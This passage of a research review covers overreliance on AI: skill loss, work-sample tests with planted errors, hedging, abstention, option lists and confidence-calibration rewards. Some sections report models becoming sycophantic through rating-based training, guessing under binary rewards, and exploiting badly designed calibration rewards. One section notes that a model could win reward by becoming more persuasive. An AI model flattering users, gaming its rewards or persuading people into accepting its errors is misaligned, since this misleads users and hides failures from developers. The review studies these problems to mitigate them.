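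That experiment didn't test scheduled practice, in which people who normally use AI work without it at regular intervals. Some of the cancer specialists in Ehsan and colleagues' study did this on their own initiative, but the researchers didn't measure whether it preserved their skills.

Calculators offer a rough parallel. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites research from the 1980s which found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching didn't harm pupils' pencil-and-paper skills, except in the fourth grade. In the Polish colonoscopy study, however, the doctors' unaided work appeared to decline even though they regularly had days without AI. Scheduled practice without AI is therefore reasonable to propose, but it hasn't been proven to work.

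Practicing without the AI also lowers accuracy on the practice cases. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that without practice the person's own accuracy would drop from 70% to 60%, and the accuracy of the person and AI together from 81% to 78%. If the person handles one case in 20 alone, the practice must prevent just over a quarter of the decline to make up for the accuracy lost on those cases.

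### After a few months, or a new model

None of these experiments shows that the effects of training last. The French pupils took their test two days after the workshop, and participants in the debugging and traffic light experiments took theirs in the same session as the training.

Learning where one model fails can also lead people to worse decisions when a new model replaces it. In the traffic light task, the AI was right on only 62% of photos with one to four lights. Suppose users get 75% of these photos right on their own and have learned to ignore the AI on them, which makes them 13 points more accurate than if they followed it. If an update raises the AI's accuracy on these photos to 90%, ignoring it makes them 15 points less accurate than if they followed it. General knowledge of AI and skill at the task should be less affected by an update, because neither depends on one model's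 errors.

A model's mistakes can change even without an update. In tests by Peh and colleagues, a language model made a particular mistake in 9 of 10 runs. After the researchers added six facts to the materials that didn't change the task for a person, the model made the mistake in only 4 of 10. An employer would therefore have to keep checking that its lessons still match the system, and preparing new lessons requires new records of how both people and the AI perform.

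### Testing the skill on real work

Asking people how well they use AI is a poor way to find out whether training worked. In the French school, pupils' questionnaire answers didn't reliably predict how they used the chatbot. Peh and colleagues propose a work-sample test, in which candidates do a realistic task with a live AI. To test whether candidates check the AI's work, software inserts errors into its draft, which also contains surprising but true statements. Candidates have to correct the errors and leave the rest alone.

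The two results can be combined into a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors corrected) − *z*(share of true statements changed)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. Suppose two candidates check several drafts containing 20 errors and 80 true statements:

| | Errors corrected | True statements changed | Sensitivity |
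|---|---|---|---|
| Careful candidate | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 2.12 |
| Suspicious candidate | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 1.28 |

A test that counted only corrected errors would rank the suspicious candidate first, so Peh and colleagues require candidates to do well on both measures.

How suspicious a candidate should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as with the threshold for approving a loan. If missing an error is ten times as bad as changing a true statement, it makes sense to change any statement with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being wrong.

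Some candidates might pass by pasting the task into the AI and submitting its reply. Peh and colleagues therefore try this on each question before using it, and again whenever the model changes. They currently make five attempts per question, and even five failures show only that copying works less than 45% of the time. If copying works half the time, a test needs three times as many such questions to be equally precise. After candidates submit their work, the researchers also switch the AI off and ask them what their work means or does, since people can submit a correct answer without understanding it.

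In one trial of the grading rules, only one of 155 simulated copying attempts reached the passing standard. But all the evidence so far comes from simulations, and Peh and colleagues work for the institute that is developing the test as a commercial product. They still need to compare scores with supervisors' judgements of real work to find out whether people who pass use AI well in their jobs.

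## What can the AI model itself do to prevent overreliance?

What users learn about one model's failures may not apply to the next. Developers can instead design the model's responses to include expressions of uncertainty, refusals to answer, several options or questions about what the user thinks. The evidence is strongest for expressions of uncertainty, but they help mainly when people can check the answer or when the expressions accompany wrong answers.

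### Why language models invite overreliance

A language model will answer almost any question, and its prose is just as fluent when the answer is made up. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) lists other features that can make users overestimate a model. These include friendly, humanlike conversation, citations and structured answers that look like an expert's work, and a tendency to agree with the user (sycophancy). The range of tasks a model can attempt adds to the problem, because people struggle to predict from its success in one field whether it will fail in another.

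Training contributes to overreliance because developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to prefer confident answers whether or not they are right. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that such training can also make models more sycophantic. Another common method gives the model one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this encourages guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns none.

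A chatbot's tone and its agreement with users can both influence them. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who had tools for checking a chatbot's answers still agreed with its wrong answers more often when it was warm than when it was neutral. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a more sycophantic chatbot moved people further towards the option they already favoured, while the ordinary version, if anything, moved them away from it.

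### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

The way a model words its confidence strongly affects how often people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". When the model simply wrote "I would answer it's", they relied on 68%.

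*I’m Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested whether such phrases reduce overreliance. It asked 404 people eight yes/no medical questions, which they could research however they liked. Most also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of them wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…"). The table shows how often participants' final answers were right:

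| | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with "It's not clear" | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

These figures are estimates from separate statistical models, so the last column isn't an average of the other two. Only the first-person hedges made people significantly more accurate overall than the AI without hedges did. Even with those hedges, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

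The gain is surprising because the researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was wrong. The hedges probably helped by making people check. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Searching does little harm to accuracy when the AI is right, since it will usually confirm the answer. If people can't check, a random hedge can only reduce their trust in right and wrong answers alike.

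*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested hedges in a task where the AI's choices were harder to check. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI chose a piece and placed it. In most groups, participants couldn't see the piece and had to decide from the AI's message whether to accept the placement. The AI had chosen the right piece about 36% of the time. The last column below is calculated from the other two using that rate.

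| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | Right judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Added description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong placements only | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, plus hedges when the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and the AI's board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

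When hedges marked exactly the placements that were wrong, they helped people about as much as seeing the board, but the researchers had to know which placements were wrong to do this. When they based the hedges on the model's own uncertainty instead, people did no better than with the description alone. About 69% of the hedged placements were wrong, compared with 64% of all placements, so the hedges gave people almost no information about which placements to doubt.

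The models' uncertainty was a poor guide partly because they could be confidently wrong. When Poelitz and colleagues replaced distinctive pieces with lookalikes, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. They often chose a single wrong piece with about as much confidence as they had chosen the right one. They also rarely asked which piece the person meant. GPT-5 asked after about 17% of instructions, GPT-5.5 after 6% and GPT-4.1 after 3.5%.

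The added description is easier to put into practice because the model doesn't have to detect its own errors. It only has to report precisely what it did, so the person can compare that with what they wanted. The description cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points and barely reduced acceptance of right ones. However, participants only judged recordings and couldn't ask the AI questions or correct it.

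More detailed signs of uncertainty aren't always better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. A more structured display led people to click fewer links and search the web less often, perhaps because they treated it as a substitute for checking.

### Declining to answer

A model that declines to answer gives people no wrong advice to follow. Withholding uncertain advice worked well in the experiments with alien puzzles and Wikipedia statements, but it could change how people treat the advice they still get.

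Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The other had been told that the AI gave advice only when this was likely to help, and twice saw the message "No advice available". Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and accepted it at these rates:

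| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial expertise highest (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When the AI sometimes declined to give advice, acceptance of the advice it did give rose among self-rated experts compared with the rest. The small drop among the others could be due to chance. Among experts whose first choice was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, but held up when it sometimes declined. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constantly weighing advice had worn the experts down. Experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the rise in acceptance.

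The experiment doesn't show whether abstention reduces overreliance, because the AI's advice was always sound and the researchers chose at random when to withhold it. For the self-rated experts, the problem was underreliance. If a real model withheld advice only when it was likely to be wrong, its remaining advice would be better, and accepting more of it would make sense. If it withheld advice for other reasons, such as legal caution, the same rise in acceptance could lead people to follow more wrong advice.

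### Several options in place of one

After the trial in which analysts adopted an agent's assigned preferences, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggested that agents could make the best case for each option. The closest large test with professionals is discouraging, although the system wasn't a language model and didn't argue for its options. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care doctors difficult fictitious cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had rated every possible choice in advance.

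| Advice | Chose a best-rated treatment | Would have, by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw several options did no better than doctors without AI. Those who saw one recommendation did best, though their lead was statistically significant only over those told what to avoid. They did well despite poor advice because many responded to a bad recommendation by choosing a similar treatment, such as slightly more fluid, which was usually much better than a less similar one. Doctors with several options tended to pick one from the list whether the list was good or bad.

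Sivaraman and colleagues think that a single recommendation made doctors reconsider the patient, while several options made them try to understand the AI instead. One doctor complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Listing options without reasons may therefore add work without helping people choose, and including the arguments for each option could help more.

For personal questions, several answers may all be reasonable, and a model must also decide whose values to argue from. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* examined which advisers people prefer in such cases. Its 121 participants, from the US and Britain, filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers replied to each:

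- One recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured, and argued from those values. Participants chose it 31% of the time as the one they would ask for advice.
- Another recommended the same decision but argued from the opposing value. Participants chose it 29% of the time.
- The third argued from the participant's values for the opposite decision. Participants chose it 40% of the time.

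The researchers suggest that people may want an alternative view that respects what they care about. If so, developers could make models popular without making them agreeable. But two of the three advisers recommended the favoured decision, so they split the votes of people who wanted it, and together they received 60%. Someone who tossed a coin to pick a decision, then chose an adviser who supported it, would choose the third adviser half the time. The favoured decision was also only a guess from the questionnaire, and participants may have preferred the other one.

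Participants then considered using the same three advisers for new tasks, such as responding to a conflict or screening job applicants. They turned down all three in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a reply to a friend for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. People seem more cautious about delegating a decision than about asking for advice, though the tasks also differed. The study didn't measure how closely participants would follow the advice.

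### Asking for the user's view first

A model could also ask what the user thinks before it answers. Like requiring users to answer first, this can't fully prevent overreliance, because analysts who had already stated a preference still often gave it up when the agent disagreed.

Asking people for their view first could even backfire with a sycophantic model, because their answer gives the model a view to agree with. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined a chatbot meant to help people reflect on their plans, and found that people expressed their plans more firmly as the conversation went on. The researchers had expected the chatbot to help people explore decisions without settling them. People worded the decisions the chatbot asked for about as firmly as those they volunteered, with average certainty ratings of 4.31 and 4.35. These ratings don't show whether the questions helped,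 because a firmer plan isn't necessarily a better one.

A model can also support a discussion among people. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 15 of 46 groups without a facilitator reached the correct decision, compared with 26 of 46 in each of two conditions where a language model facilitated. Because the comparison groups had no facilitator, a person in that role might have helped just as much.

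### Rewarding honest confidence

For a model to express doubt at the right moments, its confidence has to be well calibrated. Damani and colleagues trained a model to give a confidence score with each answer, and rewarded it as follows:

Reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 100% confidence, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.2. If it states 60%, it scores 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36, which is the highest average it can get.

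A model that states its confidence honestly and has a chance *p* of being right earns *p*² on average. This rises with *p*, so the model has no reason to choose a worse answer just because that answer's chances are easier to judge. Some other rewards for honest confidence lack this property. If the penalty were logarithmic, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

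Damani and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training on the right-or-wrong reward, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. On questions like those in training, the expected calibration error was 0.03 with their method and 0.37 with ordinary training, while accuracy was about the same (62.1% and 63.0%, respectively). On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21 instead of 0.46. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar questions, but the model's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average.

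*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models can exploit badly designed rewards in practice too, losing accuracy mainly on harder questions. A developer who checked only average accuracy might not notice the loss.

Developers could also train a model to decline when it is unsure, by scoring a wrong answer lower than no answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). With a penalty of 4 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. The penalty should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does.

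### Rewarding what people do with the answer

These rewards score the model's answers and don't measure whether people use those answers well. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines a well-calibrated model as one whose text enables readers to make calibrated forecasts. If doctors read a model's clinical notes and conclude that certain patients have a 70% chance of pneumonia, about 70% of those patients should have it. This definition applies to long texts, where a single confidence score would give readers little help in deciding which statements to trust.

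A developer could reward the model whenever the user decides correctly. This would remove the incentive to flatter, since agreeing with a user's mistake would bring no reward. But a model that is more accurate than its user could get more reward just by becoming more persuasive. The user would then accept more of its errors without getting any better at spotting them.

To avoid this, a developer could also score how people respond when the model is wrong, or how well they later decide without it. Both would be slow and expensive to measure because they need real people, and measuring lasting skill would take weeks or months of follow-up. In the experiments with hedges, abstention and lists of options, researchers arranged the behaviour themselves and tested how people reacted, which is much easier than training a model on those reactions.

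### Measuring reliance in a conversation

Any such reward needs a measure of reliance, and the usual ones fit chatbots badly. Someone who writes a report with a language model may exchange twenty messages, keep one paragraph and borrow an idea from another, so there is no single first answer, piece of advice and final answer to compare. Ibrahim and colleagues propose several replacements:

- To measure how much of the model's text people adopt, researchers could count the edits between the user's draft and the final version, and compare the meaning of sentences and paragraphs.
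- To see how influence builds up, they could track what users adopt turn by turn, including whether an early suggestion anchors later decisions.
- To test whether people can spot mistakes, they could plant errors in the model's answers, plot how often people rely on answers against how often the answers are correct, and record whether people open sources or ask follow-up questions.
- For advice without a right answer, they could follow users for days or weeks to see whether they achieved their goals and how they felt.

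The first two measures show only how much people rely on the model, not whether they should. They would not distinguish someone who left an excellent draft unedited from someone who left a bad one unedited because they hadn't read it. Planted errors address this, but using them at work raises the same ethical problem as probe questions.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by outcomes, so that overreliance may be defined as relying on the model and failing to get the desired result. By that definition, a person who sends a good job application written with AI has overrelied if the employer hires someone else. Their definition of underreliance avoids this problem, because a failure counts only if relying on the model would have brought success. The definition of overreliance needs a similar condition, that the person would have done better by relying on the model less.

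### Useful now or able to judge later

The AI behaviour that helps a user most with the current task may not leave them able to judge the next answer. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared undergraduate statistics students who had guided help from a language model, unrestricted access to one, or no access. In the fourth practice session, the unrestricted group had the highest average, though the differences weren't significant. On the following quiz, which students took without help, the guided group scored about 16 points higher than the unrestricted group (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 33) and 23 points higher than the no-access group (5 to 39).

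These comparisons were exploratory and the intervals are wide, but they fit the experiment with Turkish school students, where the chatbot that gave answers raised practice scores and lowered exam scores. Rewarding a model for practice scores would favour unrestricted help over guidance, and rewarding it for quiz scores would do the opposite. Student ratings might not reveal the difference, since the Turkish students who used that chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less.

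Developers also see the drawbacks of a cautious model sooner than its benefits. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, the first-person hedges that reduced overreliance most also made people less willing to use the system, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 without hedges. A company can measure that reluctance within days, but it may never learn that a hedge prevented a wrong diagnosis or helped a user keep a skill.

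More accurate models will make fewer errors, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the remaining errors will be harder to detect because the answers will be more convincing. Users will also have less reason to check, and less practice at it. How much this matters depends on the user. Someone who wants a letter translated may never need to translate one alone, while a trainee radiologist will have to recognise a tumour that the AI misses. When a model can't tell from a question which kind of help the person needs, it could ask them.
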